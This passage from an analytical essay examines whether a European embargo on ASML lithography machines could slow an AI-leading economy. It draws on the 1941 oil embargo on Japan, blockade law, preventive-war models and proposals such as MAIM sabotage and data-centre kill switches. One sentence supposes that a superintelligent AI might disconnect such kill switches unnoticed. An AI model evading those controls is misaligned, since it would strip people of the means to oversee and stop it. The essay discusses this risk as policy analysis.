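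Dada also co-wrote *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario published two days before the order, in which Europe makes poor use of its position. ASML is Europe's one real source of leverage in the scenario. Europe has too little computing power of its own to run key systems, and in the final chapter Washington forces it to give up ASML, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*. The scenario proposes making Europe indispensable by building up more of what others need. This would give Europe leverage, but it isn't a plan to withhold machines.

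The most direct proposal comes from the Dutch historian Arend Jan Boekestijn, who argued in *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS* (December 2026) that the United States should get no more ASML machines unless Europe gets access to the best American models. Under his proposed deal, Europe would have guaranteed access to American AI and AI chips, the United States would keep getting machines, maintenance and upgrades, and the two would decide together what to sell to China.

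If Washington refused, Boekestijn would open secret talks with Xi and offer some ASML machines for rare earths, but not machines that would give China's armed forces the fastest chips. This resembles Davidson's advice to side with the United States while keeping China as a fallback. Boekestijn admits that the Dutch government is far from considering his plan.

All these proposals aim to secure access to AI rather than to slow American growth. A successful deal would speed up that growth, because ASML would keep supplying American chipmakers. The proposals matter for an embargo mainly because a believable threat requires governments to prepare to stop deliveries. Governments that never did so for the sake of a bargain would be even less ready to stop deliveries for several years.

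### Whether European law would allow it

The Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 EU law, lets the EU retaliate, including by restricting exports, when a foreign government uses trade measures or threats to make the EU or one of its members change a policy. Boekestijn doubts that the law would cover a refusal to supply AI models. He appears to be right about June 2026, because the United States stopped a company from supplying a product without demanding anything from Europe.

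The MATCH Act looks much closer to the definition of coercion, because it would threaten Dutch exports to make the Netherlands change its export controls by a deadline. The EU could arguably call this coercion, though the United States would reply that it was protecting national security. The Commission would first have to examine the case, and a qualified majority of member states would then have to agree, which could take around six months.

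The instrument would be little use for an embargo meant to slow the leader, because a country doesn't coerce others just by outgrowing them. The instrument might apply if the leader also used its AI to extract concessions, but the leader could avoid that by keeping its best AI at home and making no demands.

The Netherlands could also act under national law without waiting for the other 26 member states, because each state decides its own export controls. Boekestijn says that Dutch export law gives no basis for commercial retaliation. But it does allow controls on security grounds, and a Dutch government that really feared the leader's power could try to use those. Restricting exports to bargain over AI access therefore seems harder to justify legally than an embargo based on fear.

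The Dutch would face Washington alone if they acted without the rest of the EU, but involving the whole EU is also risky. Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* points out that eastern members need American troops to deter Russia and might give way under pressure. It suggests that a joint European position could be weaker than separate national ones in a stand-off over AI models.

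### What Washington could do in return

The simplest American response would be to stop Cymer from exporting light sources. ASML couldn't finish an EUV machine without one, so it would lose its sales to Taiwan and South Korea as well as to the United States. Boekestijn and Dylan both treat this dependence as a major weakness. Boekestijn adds that cutting off the light sources would also hurt the United States, since TSMC needs ASML's machines to make chips for Nvidia.

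An American ban on light sources would keep anyone from getting new EUV machines. This would be a terrible result for the Dutch if they were bargaining for access to AI, because they would lose ASML's whole business, but it would help them if they were trying to slow the leader. To undo a Dutch embargo, the United States would have to force the Netherlands to resume sales, and tariffs, financial sanctions or the leverage it has from protecting Europe militarily would work better than the ban.

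Dubach argues in *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?* that the threat of a Dutch response makes Washington less likely to cut Europe off from AI. That is plausible in theory, since blocking ASML's machines would hurt American chip factories too. But the former officials Dylan interviewed never worried about it, and the United States gave its order anyway in June 2026.

A Dutch embargo that only stopped ASML from selling to factories in the United States would also leave American AI companies able to buy chips from TSMC, which is ASML's biggest customer and makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan. To slow the United States much, the Netherlands would have to cut off Taiwan as well, or persuade Taiwan, which depends on American protection, to stop selling chips to Americans.

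The same machines are therefore a much better weapon against China than against the United States. If the Netherlands cut off a leading China, American pressure and law would support the ban, and the United States could help the Dutch if China retaliated. A ban on a leading United States would target the country that supplies the machines' light sources and much of the Netherlands' defence.

### Lost customers

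ASML couldn't make up for lost exports by selling its machines at home. Europe provided less than 1% of its revenue in 2025, and DCD's *ASML's revenue share drops to zero percent in Europe* reports that it has sold "absolutely nothing" there in 2026. In *The Limits of Leverage*, guywj argues that withholding machines would weaken the chokepoint, because ASML improves its EUV machines by working closely with the few customers who buy them. A customer that lost its supply would also look for a replacement, and others might do the same because they could be next.

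A rich coalition could replace ASML's lost revenue. ASML's revenue in 2025 was €32.7 billion, while the Commission's investment plan amounts to about €42 billion a year from all sources. Replacing the lost contact with TSMC, Intel and Samsung would be much harder, because ASML learns from their factories how well its newest machines work.

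## From embargo to blockade and preventive war

A coalition could pay ASML for its lost sales, but money would be little help if the embargo started a war. The states behind the embargo might turn to force if it failed, and if it worked, the leader might use force to take what it could no longer buy.

Iraq is an example of the first. On 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with it. Later that month the Council let navies stop ships that might be breaking the ban. The sanctions cut Iraq's national output by about half from its pre-war level, but its army stayed in Kuwait, and in January 1991 an American-led coalition attacked. Some people argued that the sanctions would have worked with more time, but the coalition waited less than six months.

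Iraq was much weaker than the coalition. Embargoing states would be far less tempted to use force against the United States or China, though they might also use it against a member that left the embargo, as Napoleon did when he invaded Russia.

### The oil embargo on Japan

The best-known example of the second is the American oil embargo of 1941. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and imported about 90% of its oil, at least three-quarters of it from the United States. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) describes how Washington cut off other goods first. It banned sales of high-octane aviation fuel and some scrap metal in July 1940, all scrap iron in September, iron ore and steel in December, and copper in January 1941.

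President Franklin Roosevelt left most oil out of the 1940 ban because he expected a complete cut-off to make Japan attack the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia), the only other convenient source. He told his advisers this in October 1940. According to a document in the US State Department's published records, the ban covered only the very high grade of aviation fuel that American forces used. Most of the 9.2 million barrels then at issue was good enough for Japanese aircraft.

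In July 1941, Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, which put them within reach of British Malaya and the Dutch oilfields. Roosevelt responded on 26 July by freezing Japan's assets in the United States, so Japan needed American permission to spend its dollars. Britain and the Netherlands froze Japanese assets too. American officials then refused every Japanese request, and Japan lost between half and three-quarters of its foreign trade.

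Japan had enough oil for 18 to 24 months of normal use, less if it went to war. In September the government's planning chief, Teiichi Suzuki, warned that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilians. Prime Minister Hideki Tojo feared that Japan would become a "third-class nation" in two or three years if it waited.

The United States would restore trade only if Japan withdrew from China and Indochina. Japan's leaders saw that as giving up their empire and depending permanently on American goodwill. In December 1941 they instead invaded Southeast Asia and attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to protect the invasion.

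Japan's leaders knew that American industry was about ten times the size of Japan's. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the Pearl Harbor attack, had warned two months earlier against starting a war with so little chance of success. Dean Acheson, the State Department official who oversaw the embargo, had thought that no rational Japanese leader would attack, because war would be disastrous for Japan. But Japan's leaders compared war with the decline they expected under the embargo, and thought their chances were getting worse every month.

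### Whether Roosevelt meant to stop all the oil

Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt wanted a total cut-off. He told Harold Ickes, a cabinet member, that he would use the freeze as a "noose around Japan's neck" and give it a jerk now and then, which suggests he meant to let some oil through. *1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지* (안, 2024), a Korean study of the freeze, explains that the two standard accounts accept this but disagree about why the oil stopped. Irvine Anderson blamed bureaucratic confusion, while Jonathan Utley thought Acheson stopped the oil on his own authority. Record agrees that officials turned a partial embargo into a total one. When Roosevelt found out in August, he left the total embargo in place, perhaps because resuming sales would have looked like a retreat.

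McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2013), in *Democracy, Deception, and Entry into War*, debate a different view. The historian Marc Trachtenberg cites evidence, found by Waldo Heinrichs in the 1980s, that Roosevelt himself approved the full embargo through a trusted official, Sumner Welles. Trachtenberg thinks Roosevelt expected war with Japan and wanted it as a way into the war against Germany. The political scientist Dan Reiter doesn't dispute that Roosevelt made the decision, and adds that newspapers called it a full embargo from the start, but he argues that Roosevelt was trying to deter Japan. Lehmann (2009) also concludes that the embargo was deliberate, and traces it to American policy going back to the First World War.

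The newspaper reports are inconclusive. The United Press Association's *Embargo on Oil*, a report from Washington on 1 August, opens by saying that Roosevelt had stopped petrol and oil exports to Japan, but later says that the order still allowed some petroleum products in the usual pre-war quantities. The evidence that Roosevelt knew about the cut-off seems strong, but the evidence that he wanted a Pacific war is much weaker. Record notes that Roosevelt's army and navy chiefs wanted to avoid one while Germany was the greater threat.

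Japan had the same amount of oil left in both accounts. Both are worrying for other states considering an embargo, because a limited embargo can become total without the president deciding that it should, if Anderson or Utley is right, or a government may impose a total embargo because it expects war, if Trachtenberg is right.

### What an AI leader could seize

An explosively growing economy would have less reason to attack than Japan did. A leader that expected to replace an embargoed machine in one to five years could wait. It might also gain little from conquest. Japan could pump oil from captured wells, but an army that captured ASML's factory would still need Zeiss's mirrors, Cymer's light sources and engineers willing to work for it. Ore and oil are easier to seize, though the leader could usually get them by paying more.

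If China led, Taiwan would be in the most danger. China already claims the island, and if an embargo ended its access to Taiwanese chips, it would have less to lose by invading. It might not be able to run TSMC's factories without foreign parts and repairs, but capturing or destroying the factories would also cut off most of the United States' supply of advanced chips. That could be reason enough to invade if the two countries were close rivals.

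If the United States were in the lead, it would have little need to invade another country for lithography machines, because it has many other ways to pressure the Dutch.

### What a blockade adds

If some countries kept selling to the leader despite an embargo, the states enforcing it might try a naval blockade. This would largely solve the problem of defection, because sellers couldn't deliver by sea.

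Moving from an embargo to a blockade would also change the legal position. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that a state doesn't have to keep trading with another unless a treaty requires it. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, however, includes blockading another state's ports or coasts. A blockade is lawful only in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission, which American and Chinese vetoes would rule out here. When President John F. Kennedy sent the navy to stop Soviet missiles reaching Cuba in 1962, he called the operation a "quarantine", partly to avoid calling it a blockade.

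People sometimes confuse embargoes with blockades when they discuss 1941. Friar Musings' *The Start of the Asia-Pacific War*, a blog post, answers readers who argued that the oil embargo was a blockade and that the United States therefore started the war. The United States refused to sell its own oil, but its navy didn't stop other countries' tankers from reaching Japan. Record still thinks sanctions can be "tantamount to an act of war", though this describes how they feel to the target better than their legal status.

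The traditional rules of naval war require a blockading state to announce the blockade, enforce it effectively and treat all countries' ships alike. If China led in AI and the United States blockaded it, the US Navy would have to stop Brazilian ore ships as well as Chinese ones, and each time it did, it could start a dispute with a country that had stayed out of the embargo. The rules also forbid closing neutral ports, so cargo could still reach China overland through a neutral neighbour.

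Russia could supply China by land, and chips are light enough to transport by air. A naval blockade would therefore be much better at stopping ore and oil than at stopping the inputs that are hardest to replace. It would not stop the leader from selling AI services over cables. A blockade of the United States is hard to imagine, given its navy, its two long coasts and its land borders with Canada and Mexico.

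### Why a declining state might attack

War is so destructive that two states should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained how a commitment problem might still lead them to fight when one is growing stronger. The rising state can promise to treat the other well, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is strong enough to break it. Robert Powell later developed the argument and showed that bargaining fails when power shifts far enough and fast enough.

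A simple model shows when a declining state would start a preventive war. Suppose what the two states are competing over is worth 1 today and V over the whole future. The declining state has a chance p1 of winning a war now and a smaller chance p2 of winning one later. The winner takes everything, and the war costs the declining state c.

If it waits, the most the rising state can give it is all of today's 1. After that, it gets nothing, or it fights with worse odds. So it fights now if:

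p1(1 + V) − c > 1 + max(0, p2V − c)

Suppose V is 10, p1 is 0.5 and p2 is 0.1. If war costs 1, fighting now is worth 0.5 × 11 − 1 = 4.5 and waiting is worth 1, so the declining state attacks, even though it is as likely to lose as to win. If war costs 5, fighting now is worth only 0.5, so the state waits.

| Situation | The declining state attacks if war costs less than |
|---|---|
| V = 10, p1 = 0.5, p2 = 0.1 | 4.5 |
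| Same, but its chance of winning now is 30% | 2.3 |
| Same, but the future is worth only 2 | 0.5 |
| Same, but its later chance is 30% | 4.5 |
| Same, but its later chance is 45% or more | It never attacks |

Explosive growth would make V large, because the country that came out ahead might permanently control most of the world's output. It would also make p2 fall quickly. Both effects make a preventive war more likely. Nuclear weapons make one less likely, since they could make c larger than anything a state could win.

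### How strong an embargo would have to be

An embargo could prevent the war by keeping p2 high. McCormack and Pascoe (2017) make this argument in *Sanctions and Preventive War*. They argue that sanctions can smooth a shift in power that would otherwise lead to preventive war, and support this with a formal model and two cases of sanctions meant to destroy an enemy's military capability.

In the example above, a weak embargo doesn't do that. If it raises the declining state's later chance of winning from 10% to 30%, the state still attacks at the same costs as before. The embargo has to raise that chance to 45% to prevent the attack. If imposing the embargo also costs the state 0.5, it has to raise the chance to 50%, which means stopping the decline altogether.

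A very strong embargo creates the opposite danger, because the leader is then the one in decline, as Japan was in 1941. Suppose the leader, like its rival, has an even chance of winning today, values the future equally, and would lose as much from a war. It attacks if it expects its own chance to fall below 45%, which would put its rival's above 55%. The embargo therefore keeps the peace only if it leaves the rival's later chance between 45% and 55%.

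No government could aim that precisely. The exact range depends on made-up numbers, and it widens if today's stakes are larger relative to the future. But McCormack and Pascoe's model points to a similar middle range. Moderate sanctions lower the chance of war, while weak or overly destructive ones can raise it, according to *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, Peace Science Digest's summary of their paper.

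### What the leader expects from future trade

The political scientist Dale Copeland has a related explanation for why sanctions sometimes provoke war. Liberals have long argued that trade makes war less likely because both sides would lose by fighting. Realists answer that a state that depends on others for vital goods may fight to secure them. Copeland argues that either can be right, depending on whether the state expects trade to continue. Dependence gives it a reason to keep the peace if it does, but a reason to fight before it runs short if it expects to be cut off.

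Japan in 1941 fits this well. It had depended on American oil for years without attacking the United States, and it attacked once it no longer expected to get any more.

Some newer evidence suggests that trade can discourage war. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026), in *Can sanctions deter wars?*, use a model of trade and diplomacy to study Russia and Ukraine. They find that the large fall in trade between the two countries after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 reduced the economic damage Ukraine would suffer in a war but made a war more likely. The result comes from a model, and other things besides trade changed between the two countries after 2014.

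Copeland's theory suggests that an embargo meant only to delay the leader risks provoking a war. The leader would have no reason to expect trade to resume, because the embargo would last until it had found a replacement for the embargoed input, whereas an embargo meant to win a concession can end when the target gives in. The risk of war would be greatest if the leader also thought that a replacement was many years away. An embargo on an input it could replace in a year would probably not be worth a war to either side.

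The embargoing states could make the leader less desperate by continuing to sell it some things, such as servicing for the machines it already has, so that it would have more to lose by attacking. Roosevelt's noose was a plan of this kind, if he meant it as he described it to Ickes.

### Sabotaging the leader's AI

Most writers on AI and preventive war worry about attacks on AI projects rather than on growing economies. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states build a system of deterrence around such attacks, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if a superpower came close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert damage, move on to cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres if nothing else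 worked. Each superpower would expect this and hold back.

Critics doubt that states would know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, similarly argues that the critical threshold would be hard to recognise in time. A state that misjudged it might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

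MIRI's *Refining MAIM* is more favourable to the idea but argues that it needs changes before it could deter anyone. Sabotage works only if outsiders can detect and interrupt some stage of AI progress, and if interrupting it stops smarter systems from being built. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is more sceptical.

Replying to the debate in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They therefore expect threats of sabotage whether or not anyone plans for them, and the proposal is meant to make those threats more stable. That is a fair answer to people who find the idea too dangerous, but it doesn't help a state see what its rival is doing.

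An industrial explosion would be easier to see than a training run. Factories and power stations are visible in satellite images, and the leader's orders for equipment would show up in other countries' sales. But it would be harder to stop by sabotage, because robot factories could be spread across a continent and make their own replacements, whereas a rival might set back an AI project by damaging a few data centres. Data centres would still be the best targets, since they would run the AI systems that effectively made up most of the leader's workforce. But attacking enough of them to slow the whole economy would be much closer to open war than to sabotage.

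### A strike by the states falling behind

Amadori and co-authors expect a war between superpowers, not just sabotage, if progress in AI is predictable or easy to observe. In their forecast, the countries that are behind will at some point realise that they will lose everything by waiting, and are then likely to attack the leader's AI programme. This is the commitment problem again, with V equal to a state's whole future and p2 close to zero.

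*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains why nuclear weapons might not prevent such an attack. A superpower would never start a full nuclear war to stop an AI project, since that would be as bad as losing the race. But it might think it could keep a smaller attack from escalating, whether it used cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons. The other side would also want to avoid a nuclear war, so it might not retaliate with full force. In the example, the attacker would be betting that the loss from war would be 1, not 5 or 50.

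Katzke and Futerman list data centres and chip factories as targets. If the United States led in AI, many of the chip factories it relied on would be in Taiwan, so a Chinese strike on American AI could begin there.

Their argument applies best to a sudden leap in military power. They say that if AI improved a country's forces gradually, as the industrial revolution did, others could keep up by developing it themselves. Explosive growth would fall somewhere between the two. An economy that doubles every year takes several years to become dominant, which gives its rivals time to respond by other means, including an embargo, but also time to decide that they can't catch up.

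Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would do better to agree not to race and to verify each other's compliance. They think each superpower would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. An embargo would make that trust harder to build, though the threat of one might persuade the leading state to negotiate.

### The self-defence clause

Amadori and co-authors propose an agreement for middle powers that includes a right to use force. Members would declare that extremely dangerous AI research is an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would let them claim self-defence. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, similarly wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international moratorium.

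The legal basis for the clause is doubtful. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may act just before an attack, but they usually mean when troops or missiles are about to move. A treaty also can't take away the rights of a country that never signed it. The members could promise not to accuse each other of aggression, but the leader and every other non-member could still accuse them.

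The clause would be even harder to apply to growth. A country that builds factories faster than its neighbours hasn't attacked anyone, and if growth alone justified self-defence, nearly every rising power in history would have been a lawful target. A coalition that feared the leader's economy would have to rely on embargoes or use force illegally.

The practical problem is bigger than the legal one. Middle powers might have a legal case, but few of them could hit data centres deep inside the United States or China, and both countries could hit back. The clause might also encourage the leading state to attack early if it thought the coalition was serious.

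### Kill switches on American data centres

Davidson's 2026 post for Forethought describes a different proposal, which he credits to the AI Futures Project. Suppose the United States and its allies agree to exchange chips for access to frontier AI. Once the allies have kept their side of the deal and the United States has superintelligence, it may no longer need them. To protect themselves, the allies would demand kill switches on American data centres beforehand, so that they could destroy the data centres if the United States withdrew their access. A related idea is to put data centres where they are easy to attack, such as in space.

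This is a direct attempt to solve the commitment problem. The allies would keep some of their power after the leader outgrew them, so the leader's promise would still have some credibility. In the example, this keeps p2 from falling.

It would also be extremely hard to get. The American government would have to give foreigners the power to disable the basis of its economy, at a time when China might be close behind and eager to steal the codes. Davidson describes it as a late step, to be taken once the world fully understands what AI can do. By then the United States might have less reason to agree. A superintelligent AI might also find a way to disconnect the switches unnoticed, so the allies would need to inspect them constantly.

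Even a working switch might be hard to use. Pressing it would amount to an attack on the United States, and the allies would have to believe that losing access to AI was bad enough to risk American retaliation. They could try to make the threat more believable by destroying only a few data centres at first. Davidson also suggests that middle powers keep nuclear forces that could survive an attack. Among the countries the post mainly addresses, only Britain and France have any.

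### How far nuclear weapons protect the states that fall behind

Preventive war makes sense only if falling behind is a disaster. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubts that it would be for a country with nuclear weapons. In an exchange with Davidson about outgrowing the world, he pointed out that the American economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either because both could threaten it with nuclear retaliation. Before nuclear weapons, a country's safety depended on the size of its economy and population, but that is no longer true for a country that can still retaliate after being attacked.

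Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, made the same case in an interview for 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. Rodriguez, who interviewed them, says they think the biggest question about AI and security is whether AI can undermine nuclear deterrence. If it can't, even a very large economic or military lead has limits.

Davidson accepted that his essay had overlooked this. But he replied that a country with such a large economic advantage would get a similar advantage in technology, and that at some point it would probably be able to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons. He called this more speculative than the rest of the argument. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly argues that nuclear weapons would protect a lagging country only for a time. The country could use that time to make its weapons harder to destroy, but without comparable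 AI it would fall behind in that effort too.

Russia or China could probably deter a country that was a few years into explosive growth, since submarines and mobile missiles are hard to find and even one that survived could destroy a city. It is much less clear that they could deter a country whose technology was decades ahead. An embargo would help a nuclear-armed rival by delaying that lead, even if it never stopped the country's growth.

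Governments that believe Winter-Levy have little reason to start a preventive war, because they think the leader can't conquer them, but those that believe Davidson have a reason to act while their weapons still work. Belief in Davidson's argument could therefore be dangerous even if he is wrong. The debate over nuclear weapons also leaves out most of the states that might join an embargo. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons of their own and rely on American protection, which would be of little use if the United States were the leader and they were in a dispute with it.

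### Whether fear of war would stop an embargo

Governments that fear war might refuse to impose an embargo, or they might choose one because it would harm them less than fighting. The Roosevelt administration's behaviour supports both possibilities. For about a year, fear of war kept Roosevelt from cutting off Japan's oil. Then the officials who most wanted a cut-off, including Acheson, argued that a tough policy would avoid war.

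Economists and political scientists have only partly explained these choices. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Rationalizing the Use of Economic Sanctions* that researchers have never convincingly explained why states use sanctions. They propose treating sanctions as part of bargaining, as Fearon and Powell treat war. Drezner (1998) argues in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* that states are more willing to sanction a target if they expect frequent conflict with it. If so, the states most likely to impose an embargo on the leader are also the most likely to fight it.

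In their recent disputes over chips and rare earths, the United States and China retaliated only with more trade measures. That is encouraging, but the restrictions were narrow and neither country thought the other was about to dominate it.

The rival great power would almost certainly prefer an embargo to war. It can stop an embargo at any time, and its nuclear weapons would make the leading country hesitate to attack. Fear of war would probably affect the suppliers more. If China led, Taiwan and Japan, which are well within range of its missiles, would want firm American guarantees before joining. The Netherlands is much further away and would have more to fear from economic retaliation than from military attack.

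Fear of war might also lead governments to choose a narrower embargo, which past cases suggest would last longer. They could further reduce the risk of war by telling the leading country exactly which goods they would withhold and what would make them lift the embargo. Roosevelt may have planned to let some oil through in 1941, but Japan had no way of knowing that.
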